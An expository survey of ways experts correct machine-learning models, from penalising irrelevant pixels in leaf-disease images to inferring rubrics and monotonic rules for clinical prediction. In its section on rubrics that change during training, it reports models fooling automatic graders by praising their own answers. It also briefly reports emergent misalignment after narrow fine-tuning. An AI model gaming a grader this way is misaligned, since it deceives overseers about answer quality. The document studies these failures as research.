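Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change the loss instead of the data. Their method, often shortened to RRR, minimises

Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The three terms have different jobs:

- The "right answers" term is the ordinary loss. yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to that class.
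- The "right reasons" term uses the expert's mask. Aₙ_d is 1 if she marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change if that pixel changed slightly. An image without a mask adds nothing to this term.
- The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θᵢ.

The logarithms keep the penalty from almost disappearing when the network is confident. Suppose a network with two classes calculates z = 2 · spots + 3 · agar and converts z into a probability of disease p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of the summed logarithms with respect to agar is 3(1 − 2p). At p = 0.99, this is −2.94, which gives a penalty of about 8.6 before multiplying by λ₁. The derivative of p itself is 3p(1 − p), which is only about 0.03 at p = 0.99 and would give a penalty of less than 0.001. Ross and colleagues found that the version with logarithms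 performed best in practice.

Developers usually choose the strength of a penalty, here λ₁, by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but this fails if those data contain the same confounder. On the original leaf images, the network scored 99% without the penalty and 95% with it, so ordinary tuning would have removed the correction. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the answers and reasons terms are about equal in size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but the network did no better than guessing when λ₁ was far larger. They mostly used 1,000, while Schramowski and colleagues chose 20 by looking at the heatmaps.

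A developer with a mask for every image could also erase the agar before training. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because human masks may be imprecise. If a mask accidentally covered the edge of a leaf, erasing the masked area would remove any spots there, while a penalty would only discourage the network from using them. With the penalty, the network would still learn something the developer didn't intend, which also happens with robots.

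The penalty can miss a network's reliance on the agar, because a derivative describes only small changes. A network's output could be flat around the typical colours of healthy and inoculated agar, with a steep step between them. The derivative would then be zero on every training image even though the agar determined the prediction. CAIPI's copies can prevent this if they vary the agar enough to cross the step.

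Schramowski and colleagues also adapted the loss to Grad-CAM by penalising the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. They gave the classes different weights because there were far fewer healthy samples. Each position in the convolutional layer summarises a patch of the image, so a position over the edge of the leaf may still carry information about the agar next to it.

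### The leaf networks after the correction

After correction, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps highlighted the leaves and, in inoculated samples, often the spots that the network had previously ignored. The researchers replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour to check whether the network had stopped using the agar.

| Network and test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
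|---|---|---|
| Colour, original images | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original images | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The lower score on the original images is expected, since the network lost a clue that worked on them. On the altered images, the correction raised the score by 6 percentage points in one test and 32 in the other. The choice of replacement colour therefore greatly affects how much the original network appears to depend on the agar. The corrected network scored 8 to 13 points lower on altered images than on original ones. It may still use the agar a little, or the artificial backgrounds may interfere with its predictions.

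The correction failed for the colour network. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 but did not get acceptable heatmaps in every run. They attribute the failure to the colour images, which offered much less evidence in the leaf itself, whereas the hyperspectral network could switch to light outside the visible range. An expert's feedback forbidding a wrong reason helps only if the data contain a right one that the network can learn.

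The mask also lets the network use any feature inside the leaf, whether or not it relates to the disease. The researchers sprayed the inoculated plants and kept them in plastic bags at full humidity for 48 hours, while the healthy discs came from untreated plants. If the treatment left traces in the tissue, the network could have learned to detect them. It can still classify inoculated leaves that have no visible spots, but it may be detecting either the disease at an early stage or the treatment. Giving the control plants the same treatment without spores would distinguish the two.

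### Six methods compared

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways of using corrections. They calculated a wrong-reason score, the share of the marked area that a heatmap still highlights, with three kinds of heatmap. One uses the gradient at the pixels, one is Grad-CAM, and one is LIME, which alters parts of an image many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. These are the results for clothes with grey squares:

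| Method | Test accuracy | Score, gradient | Score, Grad-CAM | Score, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| RRR | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| RBR, which penalises influence functions | 87.6% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| CDEP, which penalises another kind of explanation | 76.7% | 15.9% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
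| HINT, which rewards use of the right region | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| CAIPI's altered copies | 87.7% | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

A network trained on images without squares scored 89.1%, so RRR recovered essentially all of the accuracy lost to the squares. HINT didn't help here, perhaps because a network can use both the garment and the square. HINT also requires the expert to know the right reason, which is hard for an inoculated leaf that looks healthy.

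Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the content of the correction mattered by giving each method masks over an arbitrary part of the image. RRR's accuracy rose by 1.4 points with these masks, compared with 31.1 with correct ones. CDEP gained 12.2 points from arbitrary masks and 18.4 from correct ones, so much of its benefit did not come from the user's correction. RBR lost 37.3 points with arbitrary masks. When the masks covered only half of each square, RRR still gained 24.2 points, but CAIPI gained only 3.4 because the other half of the square remained in every copy of the image it made.

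The results were less clear on a real dataset of skin lesions, where some photographs include coloured patches next to the lesion. No method improved accuracy on test images without patches, although RRR with Grad-CAM reduced its own wrong-reason score from 35.2% to 0.9%. The patches may have had little effect on accuracy, or the networks may have started relying on another misleading feature instead.

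### From marked pixels to a concept

When the biologist marks agar in one image, she forbids certain pixels, but she means "don't use agar". *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a heatmap that highlights a red sports car. The network may have used the presence of a car, the fact that it is a sports car, or the colour red. A mask over the car forbids all three, even if the expert objects only to the colour.

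A few masks can be enough when the confounder looks similar in every image and is separate from the relevant evidence. With the grey squares, RRR needed a few dozen masks for 60,000 training images, while CAIPI's copies needed considerably more. In another test by Ross and colleagues, changing the rule a network used took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the training data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included masked images.

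That test also shows how a network can move to another rule. Each image in one class had four corner pixels of the same colour and three differently coloured pixels at the top, while images in the other class had neither pattern. Networks always learned the corner rule. After the researchers penalised use of the corners, the network learned the rule about the top pixels, and at intermediate settings it used a mixture. The penalty only discouraged use of the corners, so the network would have moved to the second rule whether or not that rule was valid.

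Something similar may have happened with the skin lesions. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches, the heatmaps highlighted dark corners in the photographs, which they suspect are another confounder. An expert then has to mark the corners too and check again. Ross and colleagues suggest producing alternative networks deliberately, by training one after another and penalising each new network for using what the earlier ones relied on most. The expert compares the networks and picks the one with the best reasons. On handwritten digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy without any human masks, although some later ones began to use the squares again.

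A developer can also try a model that first translates an image into concepts, such as "red" or "has wheels", and then bases its prediction on them. Teso and colleagues describe such models, which let an expert reject "red" for every image at once. But *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that the concepts can retain information about a confounder, which a model can still exploit after regularisation. For example, a model might learn a concept of "spots" that also responds to the agar.

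Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested five newer or more general methods with little data and very strong confounders. One method penalises sensitivity to a direction in the network's internal representation that stands for the confounder, so the penalty isn't tied to particular pixels. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered examples to the training data, as CAIPI does. The study didn't include CAIPI or the original RRR loss. They also found that tuning was unreliable because the validation data contained too few cases without the usual link between confounder and answer. For the leaves, such cases would be diseased samples on normal-looking agar.

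According to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), vision-language models are rapidly removing the need for people to draw masks. Once the biologist has named the agar, such a model could find it in every image, but she still has to decide that it is irrelevant.

### Whether the explanation is accurate

All these methods assume that the explanation reflects what the network computes. If it doesn't, the expert may correct a fault that isn't there, or training may change the heatmap without fixing the fault. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and chose Grad-CAM partly because earlier tests had exposed problems with other kinds of heatmap.

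Ross and colleagues reply that gradients are necessarily faithful, because they are derivatives of the network's own output. They are faithful for small changes to an image, but the example of the steep step shows that this isn't enough. Friedrich and colleagues were somewhat reassured that RRR reduced the wrong-reason score on heatmaps it hadn't used in training. However, the heatmaps sometimes contradicted each other. Grad-CAM still highlighted 24.2% of the squares for the RRR network, even though the network's accuracy suggests it no longer used them.

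Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (October 2026) tested the position of a heatmap separately from its accuracy as an explanation. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, they trained networks on 3,064 MRI images to distinguish three types of brain tumour. In one version, they added a loss that encouraged the heatmap to move with the image when it was flipped or cropped. This loss uses no expert masks, so the study isn't a direct test of RRR.

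With the extra loss, the heatmap's brightest point lay inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. Akter and colleagues then removed the most highlighted pixels step by step. If a heatmap is accurate, this should quickly lower the network's confidence, but confidence stayed slightly higher than before, averaging 0.41 instead of 0.36. The new heatmaps did better in a test that added the highlighted pixels back, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, and a third test showed no difference. The researchers conclude that a better position doesn't show that the explanation is more faithful. They used one dataset and one random seed, and the results of such tests depend on what replaces the removed pixels, as they did for the leaves.

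Misleading heatmaps are a problem because people trust them. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students identical predictions from a simulated learner. 65% believed it had learned the right rule when the explanations settled on that rule, 35% when there were no explanations, and 12% when the explanations were wrong. A biologist who sees a heatmap centred on the leaf may therefore stop checking too early. She could instead place healthy and diseased discs on fresh agar, photograph them immediately and test the network on those images. If its accuracy falls sharply, it probably still relies on the old agar, even if the heatmaps highlight only the leaf.

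## Written feedback on a language model's answers

An expert can tell a language model in words what to change, for example by asking it not to use emojis in emails to her boss. When a biologist marks agar in a photograph, the network has to infer the lesson from the pixels. The emoji request also specifies where it applies, which a push on a robot arm or a rejected radiotherapy plan never does. But the model still has to recognise which emails the request covers, and if it learns to leave emojis out of those, it may also leave them out of messages to her friends.

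### How far one comment spreads

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured this kind of over-generalisation. They used 100 pieces of feedback, each of which applies only in some situations. They wrote half of them and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In one example, the user wants only code, without any explanation, in reply to specific coding questions about the programming language Python. The researchers tested each piece of feedback on three kinds of prompt:

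| Kind of prompt | Example | The answer should |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a basic queue class in Python | Change |
| Near scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for language processing? | Stay the same |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | Stay the same |

They tested Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. The simplest approach is to add the feedback to every prompt and tell the model to apply it only where it is relevant. This becomes expensive as the list of comments grows, so Stephan and colleagues developed a training method, C3PO:

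1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback could apply, and writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection.
2. The model answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback.
3. The model revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers in scope and to keep its original answers everywhere else.

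The loss has three parts:

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope)

The last two parts are ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own original answers. They penalise changes in behaviour where the feedback doesn't apply. The first part is Direct Preference Optimization, the method for learning from pairs that also appeared in the translation experiments. For one prompt, it is

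−log σ(log r⁺ − log r⁻)

where r⁺ is the revised answer's probability divided by its probability before training, and r⁻ is the same ratio for the original answer.

This part is not enough on its own. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.22. But the loss is also 0.22 if the revised answer becomes half as likely and the original one eighth as likely. The model can therefore reduce the loss while making both answers less likely and writing something else. The first part also doesn't limit how the model changes outside the feedback's scope.

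The researchers compared each new answer with the original model's answer. A score of 1 means that the new answer follows the feedback much better, 0 means no difference, and −1 means that the old answer follows it much better. The researchers used simple rules to score 14 pieces of feedback, such as requests for shorter answers, and GPT-4 to score the others. Any change is unwanted on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so they averaged the absolute values of those scores. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the unwanted change.

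| Method | Adherence in scope | Change elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| The same, with penalties for change elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| Preference training alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

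A model that ignored the feedback would score about 0 in the first two columns and 0.5 overall. Putting the feedback in the prompt gave an overall score only slightly above 0.5, and preference training alone scored below 0.5. The prompted model followed the feedback best where it applied, but it also changed many answers it should have left alone, despite instructions to be selective. Asking it to reason about relevance first halved the unwanted changes but also made it miss many cases where the feedback did apply.

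C3PO also did better than preference training alone on in-scope prompts, which is surprising because its extra terms apply only to the other prompts. Perhaps training the model on its own original answers keeps it from drifting into answers that are neither the original nor the revision. When Stephan and colleagues tried a stricter penalty that required the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, it followed the feedback much less on in-scope prompts.

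These numbers measure how well the model reproduced the scope that GPT-4's prompts defined, because GPT-4 wrote both the in-scope and the near-scope prompts. The test prompts also came from the same categories as the training prompts. For the feedback about Python, one in-scope prompt is a question about how to implement backprop, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network. Someone with this question may well want an explanation with the code, and nobody checked with the person who gave the feedback. Only that person knows what the comment meant, and a developer could spend a few minutes showing them a dozen near-scope prompts and asking which ones it covers.

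Mistral-7B is also much less capable than current models, which may be much better at judging when an instruction applies, so the figures for prompting in particular may not hold for them. The study's test is a more lasting contribution because a developer can write near-scope prompts for any model and any comment.

Training on narrow data can also affect behaviour that has no obvious connection with it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that began to behave badly on a broad range of questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task, although the effect was uneven. They tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The training data were not expert corrections, so the results don't show that a doctor's comments would have this effect. Developers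 still have a reason to test a corrected model on unrelated questions, because a low loss on the corrected cases doesn't show how the model behaves on other questions.

### Turning comments into a rubric

After C3PO, the inferred rule exists only in the model's parameters, where the expert can't read it. The alternative is to write the rule down. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to recover reviewers' criteria from their margin comments on a text and write them as a rubric, a list that a language model can apply to new texts.

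Each criterion has four parts: the conditions under which it applies, the concern to raise, the boundaries that separate it from similar criteria, and a few real comments as examples. One criterion for research proposals covers uncited factual claims. It applies to specific facts and statistics, and its boundaries exclude general introductory statements and sentences that are merely unclear. Because the scope is written out, the reviewer could correct it.

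A language model writes a first version of the rubric from the training comments. The method then tests and revises this version:

1. A model receives a text, a passage that the reviewer commented on, and the rubric. It predicts the comment and lists the criteria it used.
2. A second model compares the prediction with the real comment, gives it a score from 0 to 10 and explains the score.
3. A third model uses these results to revise the rubric. It can add a missing criterion, split one that is too broad, clarify a boundary or merge duplicates.

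This repeats for ten rounds. A separate set of comments determines which round's rubric to keep, and a third set provides the final test.

One revision shows that the method can detect a misclassified comment. A reviewer had asked a student why a study needed 50 healthcare professionals and 50 teachers, since so many people were unlikely to help with a bachelor's thesis. The first rubric listed this comment as an example of feedback about missing detail, but the reviewer was objecting that the plan was unrealistic. The revised criterion also covers feasibility.

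Only two of the nine tasks tested used real reviewers' comments. The table also shows a simpler method, which gives the model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric.

| Task | No rubric | Three past comments | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (real comments) | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays (real comments) | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
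| Average of the seven constructed tasks | 2.16 | 3.48 | 4.31 | 4.60 |
| Average of all nine | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The overall average rose by about 2 points, but the gains on real comments were only 0.42 and 0.73. The 0.42 gain, for research proposals, is especially uncertain because it comes from one reviewer's 43 comments on three texts, and the scores without a rubric had a standard deviation of 0.57 between runs, which is larger than the gain.

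The constructed tasks favour the method because their comments came from rubrics. Yoshida and colleagues took existing benchmarks with written criteria, including HealthBench, and had a language model write comments based on those criteria. A rubric that explains the comments must therefore exist, and the method only has to recover it. A real reviewer may have no such list. She may comment on a weak argument in one text and overlook a similar one in another, or notice something that matters only in the text she is reading. In one real review, a student had written that a model's need for computing power might limit its use in clinics. The reviewer replied that only training needed this power, so the point might even be an advantage. Given the rubric, the language model predicted a comment that approved of mentioning the limitation. No general criterion would have produced the reviewer's reply,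 because it came from thinking about the student's argument.

Versions of Google's Gemini wrote the comments for the six tasks based on expert-level writing, predicted the comments in the main experiments, and graded the predictions. Yoshida and colleagues repeated three constructed tasks with DeepSeek and GPT models making the predictions, and rubrics still raised the average score from 2.16 to 3.69 with DeepSeek and from 2.12 to 3.52 with GPT. This makes it less likely that Gemini was simply giving its own predictions higher scores. Gemini was still the grader, though, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that its agreement with human judgement needs further checking.

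These tests don't measure over-generalisation, because the model is always told which passage the reviewer commented on. It has to work out what she said without having to predict whether she would comment at all, so a rubric that led to complaints about every paragraph could score just as well. Testing the conditions and boundaries properly would require passages that the reviewer read but did not comment on, which would serve the same purpose as C3PO's near-scope prompts.

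Some evidence suggests that refinement can add unnecessary criteria. For six constructed tasks, a language model scored each learned rubric against the original. Refinement raised the average score for covering the original criteria from 8.07 to 9.24 but lowered the score for avoiding excessive or unsuitable ones from 7.99 to 7.80. In the cybersecurity task, this second score fell from 8.56 to 7.50. The refined rubrics still helped improve texts. After three rounds of revision, poor drafts met an average of 4.30 more of the original criteria with the refined rubric, 4.03 more with the first rubric and 3.41 more with none.

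### Principles that explain a set of choices

Experts who only choose the better of two answers provide less information than a written comment does. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to find written principles that would explain such choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgements and look for the constitution. Formally, they want the list c of at most n principles that maximises

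agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where p_o are the original choices and p_M(c) are the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c.

The algorithm shows a language model one pair at a time and prompts it for principles that might explain the choice, such as a preference for the more polite answer. It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests each remaining principle on all the pairs and keeps those with the best balance of correct and incorrect predictions.

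Language models' choices already match many common human preferences, so it is hard to tell whether a constitution adds anything. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the choices in a set of human judgements. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices when asked to pick the better answer. A constitution inferred from 65 of the reversed choices raised its agreement to 66% on 65 new pairs of answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the effect of a written rule also depends on the model using it. On the original choices, GPT-4o's agreement was about the same with or without a constitution.

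The principles may also differ from what people had in mind. In one large set of choices, the principle of picking the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the choices it applied to. Hardly anyone sets out to reward padding, so people may have preferred more complete answers, which also tend to be longer. But a model that follows the written principle will produce padding. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations and can't show why people chose as they did. They add that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, which was also the problem with the pathologist's corrections in the first section.

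This problem is worst with few judgements. Findeis and colleagues inferred personal constitutions of three principles each for two users, who had made 9 and 12 choices, too few to set any aside for testing. A principle unrelated to a user's preferences would match at least eight of nine choices about 2% of the time. If a language model suggested 100 such principles, about two would match that well by chance. Each user's constitution improved predictions of that user's choices and not the other's, but this would also happen if some of the principles matched by chance.

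The algorithm also drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs, to avoid overly specific rules. In medicine, this could remove the most important ones. A rule about drug allergies might apply to only one answer in 50, but a doctor would still want it on the list. She can read the constitution and add the rule back, but only if she notices that it is missing.

### Rubrics that change during training

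A fixed rubric can also fail because the model learns to exploit its gaps. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that fool the automatic grader by praising their own answers, for instance telling the reader that the advice is highly relevant. This would have been hard to anticipate when writing the rubric before training.

Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. It starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At each step, another language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into new weighted criteria. Eight comparisons typically give about eight new criteria per prompt.

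Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over a full list of criteria, but the rubric contains only some of them. The error in the training gradient is then at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁

where the first factor describes how strongly the model's log probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. But in this method a language model chooses both the criterion and its weight. If it adds a criterion that the expert would reject, the rubric moves away from the true reward, and the bound doesn't account for that.

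In tests with a model of 7 billion parameters, the method improved the results on several benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares answers with those of a reference model, the two versions of OnlineRubrics differ in which earlier model supplies the comparison:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics only | 46.4% | 28.0% |
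| OnlineRubrics, compared with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Most of the large gain in the middle column disappears after the adjustment for length. With the human rubrics alone, the whole gain disappears, so the model may mainly have learned to write longer answers. OnlineRubrics still has an advantage of 2 to 4 points. It also scored slightly higher on the experts' own criteria for new science and mathematics questions, at 41.5 instead of 39.2. The added criteria therefore seem to have moved the model closer to what the experts wanted, but only a little.

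In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found that the automatic grader also often gives credit when the required content is missing. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for meeting a criterion and removed the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, a tube that keeps an artery open, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the grader gives credit to an answer that only mentions that guidelines differ between regions. If the grader applies criteria like this, an expert can write a good criterion and still have no influence on training.

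MetaRubric therefore has the grader score each criterion three ways: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The method also changes the rubric in two ways after each stage of training.

The first change is to the weights. Fan and Yoon put the criteria into four classes of severity, from nice-to-have to contraindication, each with a base weight ω. Within a class, similar criteria form a group with the weight

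w = ω · exp(τ)

The adjustment τ starts at zero and changes by η(L − L̄), where L is the group's error rate, L̄ is the average over all groups and η is the step size. For example, if η is 0.5, the average error rate is 40% and a model fails a group's criteria 60% of the time, then τ rises by 0.1 and the weight rises by about 11%. The method limits each adjustment and never lets a less severe class outweigh a more severe one with the same label.

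Keeping errors in order of severity doesn't determine the ratios between their weights, as the comparison between ten mild errors and one severe error showed. Here, the ratios depend on how often the model fails, while physicians' points in HealthBench express how much each criterion matters. It makes sense to train more on criteria the model often fails, but frequent failure doesn't make a criterion more important to a patient, so a developer should use the physicians' original points to evaluate the finished model.

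The second change is to the wording. When a criterion is vague, a language model proposes a clearer version, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The method accepts the new wording only if it brings the grades closer to those of a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. During training on HealthBench, the method changed the wording or label of 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria at least once. That is too many for physicians to check casually, although they could review a sample.

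MetaRubric usually did better than training with a fixed rubric. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it reached 13.02% accuracy on a difficult part of HealthBench, compared with 10.56% for the standard method. But another fixed-rubric method reached 13.28%, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

They also retrained the model from the start with the final rubric. It reached only 9.04%, barely above the untrained model's 8.83% and below the result with the original rubric. The final rubric had adapted to the mistakes of a model late in training, and seems to have been a poor guide for one at the beginning. An expert auditing the training would therefore need every version of the rubric, not just the last, because the whole series produced the model's behaviour.

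### When the expert's standard changes

All these methods assume that the expert had criteria before she judged the outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people partly form their criteria while grading. They asked nine professionals who build products with language models to create automatic checks for the outputs of a model that picked out well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets. Participants could approve or edit suggested criteria, write their own, and grade outputs as good or bad. The software, EvalGen, then chose the checks that best matched their grades.

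As participants saw more outputs, they added criteria and changed what existing ones meant, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Although people need criteria to grade outputs, they have to grade some to find out what their criteria are. Some participants went back to correct earlier grades. One who began by grading discovered rules that couldn't have come from the task description, and another said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

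The study was small, and its participants were developers working on an unfamiliar task for up to 40 minutes. An experienced pathologist has seen thousands of slides, so her standard for judging them should be steadier than the developers' standards were. But she may have seen very few answers from a medical chatbot, which can go wrong in ways that no colleague's advice has.

Drift makes a fixed rule less reliable because the judgements behind it may reflect different standards. Suppose a doctor grading a chatbot's answers accepts the third, which recommends ibuprofen without asking what other drugs the patient takes. By the thirtieth, she has realised how often the chatbot fails to ask, and she rejects that answer for the same omission. An algorithm that fits one rule to both grades may treat one of them as noise, or it may base the rule on an incidental difference between the answers, such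 as their length.

The developer can check for drift by having her regrade ten of the early answers without seeing her old grades. If three grades become stricter and three more lenient, she is probably inconsistent on difficult cases. If six change and all become stricter, her standard has probably changed, since six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. She should then regrade the other early answers, or the developer should leave them out.

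Drift is also a reason to let experts state criteria after they have seen some outputs. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic method on descriptions of 100 products. Using criteria that people had chosen, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while the automatic method caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, EvalGen used fewer checks but caught no more errors. Both methods missed two-thirds of the bad summaries, so good criteria still need checks that can detect when an output breaks them.

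An expert's criteria may change again whenever a new version of the model makes new kinds of mistakes. A method like OnlineRubrics could help her keep up, because it looks for differences between versions that the rubric doesn't yet cover. In their experiments, Rezaei and colleagues added the new criteria directly to the reward. A developer could instead show the expert each proposed criterion with the two answers that prompted it, and let her accept, reword or reject it before it affects training.

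## Stated and inferred rules in predicting prostate cancer survival

A developer who wants a rule from an expert can ask her for it or try to infer it from her judgements. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, examined both approaches to predicting whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They asked clinicians to state rules about survival and built these into a model. They then tested whether clinicians could tell this model from an ordinary one by looking at individual patients, because clinicians would need to be able to do this before a developer could infer anything from their choices.

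### Better survival at a worse stage

The data came from a large American cancer register. Vallon and colleagues selected 85,432 patients who were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and had either surgery to remove the prostate or radiotherapy. Of these, 74.9% were alive ten years after treatment. They left out patients who were still alive when their records ended before ten years, but kept those who had died by then. This exclusion lowers the apparent survival rate, so the model's probabilities may be wrong for real patients. Vallon and colleagues were studying how models behave and did not intend to deploy one.

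Each patient had 23 features, including age, treatment and the clinical T stage, which describes the original tumour in ten steps from cT0 to cT4. The main model was XGBoost, which builds many decision trees and adds up their outputs. To see how it used the T stage, the researchers set every test patient to the same stage, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each stage. Clinicians expect the resulting curve of survival against stage never to rise, because a worse tumour should not improve a patient's chances.

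Even when trained on 68,345 patients, the model predicted better survival at some worse stages. It made the same kind of error for PSA, a protein that doctors measure in the blood, and for one of the two Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look. The errors occurred both where there were few patients and where there were many. A neural network trained on the same data also made this error for stage, but its curve of predicted survival by stage had a very different shape.

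### Nine rules from five clinicians

Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians on how an increase in a feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. If most clinicians said the chance would always rise or always fall, the researchers discussed the feature with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine features for which an increase should only lower the chance of survival: age, other illnesses, PSA, the two Gleason patterns, and four measures of the cancer's stage.

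The T stage has ten values, so the answer that "survival never rises with the T stage" settles the order of 45 pairs of stages for every patient. The rule's scope is also explicit in the question, whereas it was not in the pathologist's remark about a missed tumour.

Such a rule is a monotonic constraint. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of the software's manual, defines a decreasing one as

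f(x₁, …, x, …, x_d) ≥ f(x₁, …, x′, …, x_d) whenever x ≤ x′

where only one feature changes. The developer switches it on by entering −1 for that feature. This is a hard constraint, and it is stricter than the clinicians' check on the curve. An average curve can fall steadily while predictions for some patients rise, but the constraint rules that out for every patient.

XGBoost enforces the rule as it builds each tree by rejecting splits that go in the wrong direction and limiting the values that later splits can produce (Koklev, 2025, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*). If every tree follows the rule, so does their sum.

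These limits can be tighter than the rule requires. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, give an example from LightGBM, a similar program. The output has to increase with some feature, and a first split gives 0.3 on the low side and 0.6 on the high side. The version they examined then capped every prediction on the low side at the midpoint, 0.45. Suppose a later split finds a group there with a true value of 0.7, while the matching group on the high side has 0.8. Predicting 0.7 would not break the rule, but the program predicts 0.45. Their most careful method recovers 0.7 but takes longer to run. Some of the accuracy lost under a constraint may therefore be due to the software rather than the expert's rule.

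In the prostate study, the rules did not measurably reduce accuracy. Vallon and colleagues trained models with and without the rules on 300 samples at each of 18 sizes, and tested every model on the same 17,087 patients. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, and average precision, another measure of ranking.

| Patients in training | Effect of the nine constraints |
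|---|---|
| 100 or 200 | Better on both measures |
| 300 to 8,000 | No clear difference on either measure |
| 68,345 (one run) | AUC of 0.77 with and without |

The gain with very few patients makes sense, because the rules supply information that data from 100 patients can't. But both measures depend only on how a model ranks patients. If a model lowered everyone's predicted survival by ten percentage points, its AUC would stay the same, but a patient choosing a treatment would get the wrong estimate. Vallon and colleagues don't report whether the constraints affected the accuracy of the probabilities.

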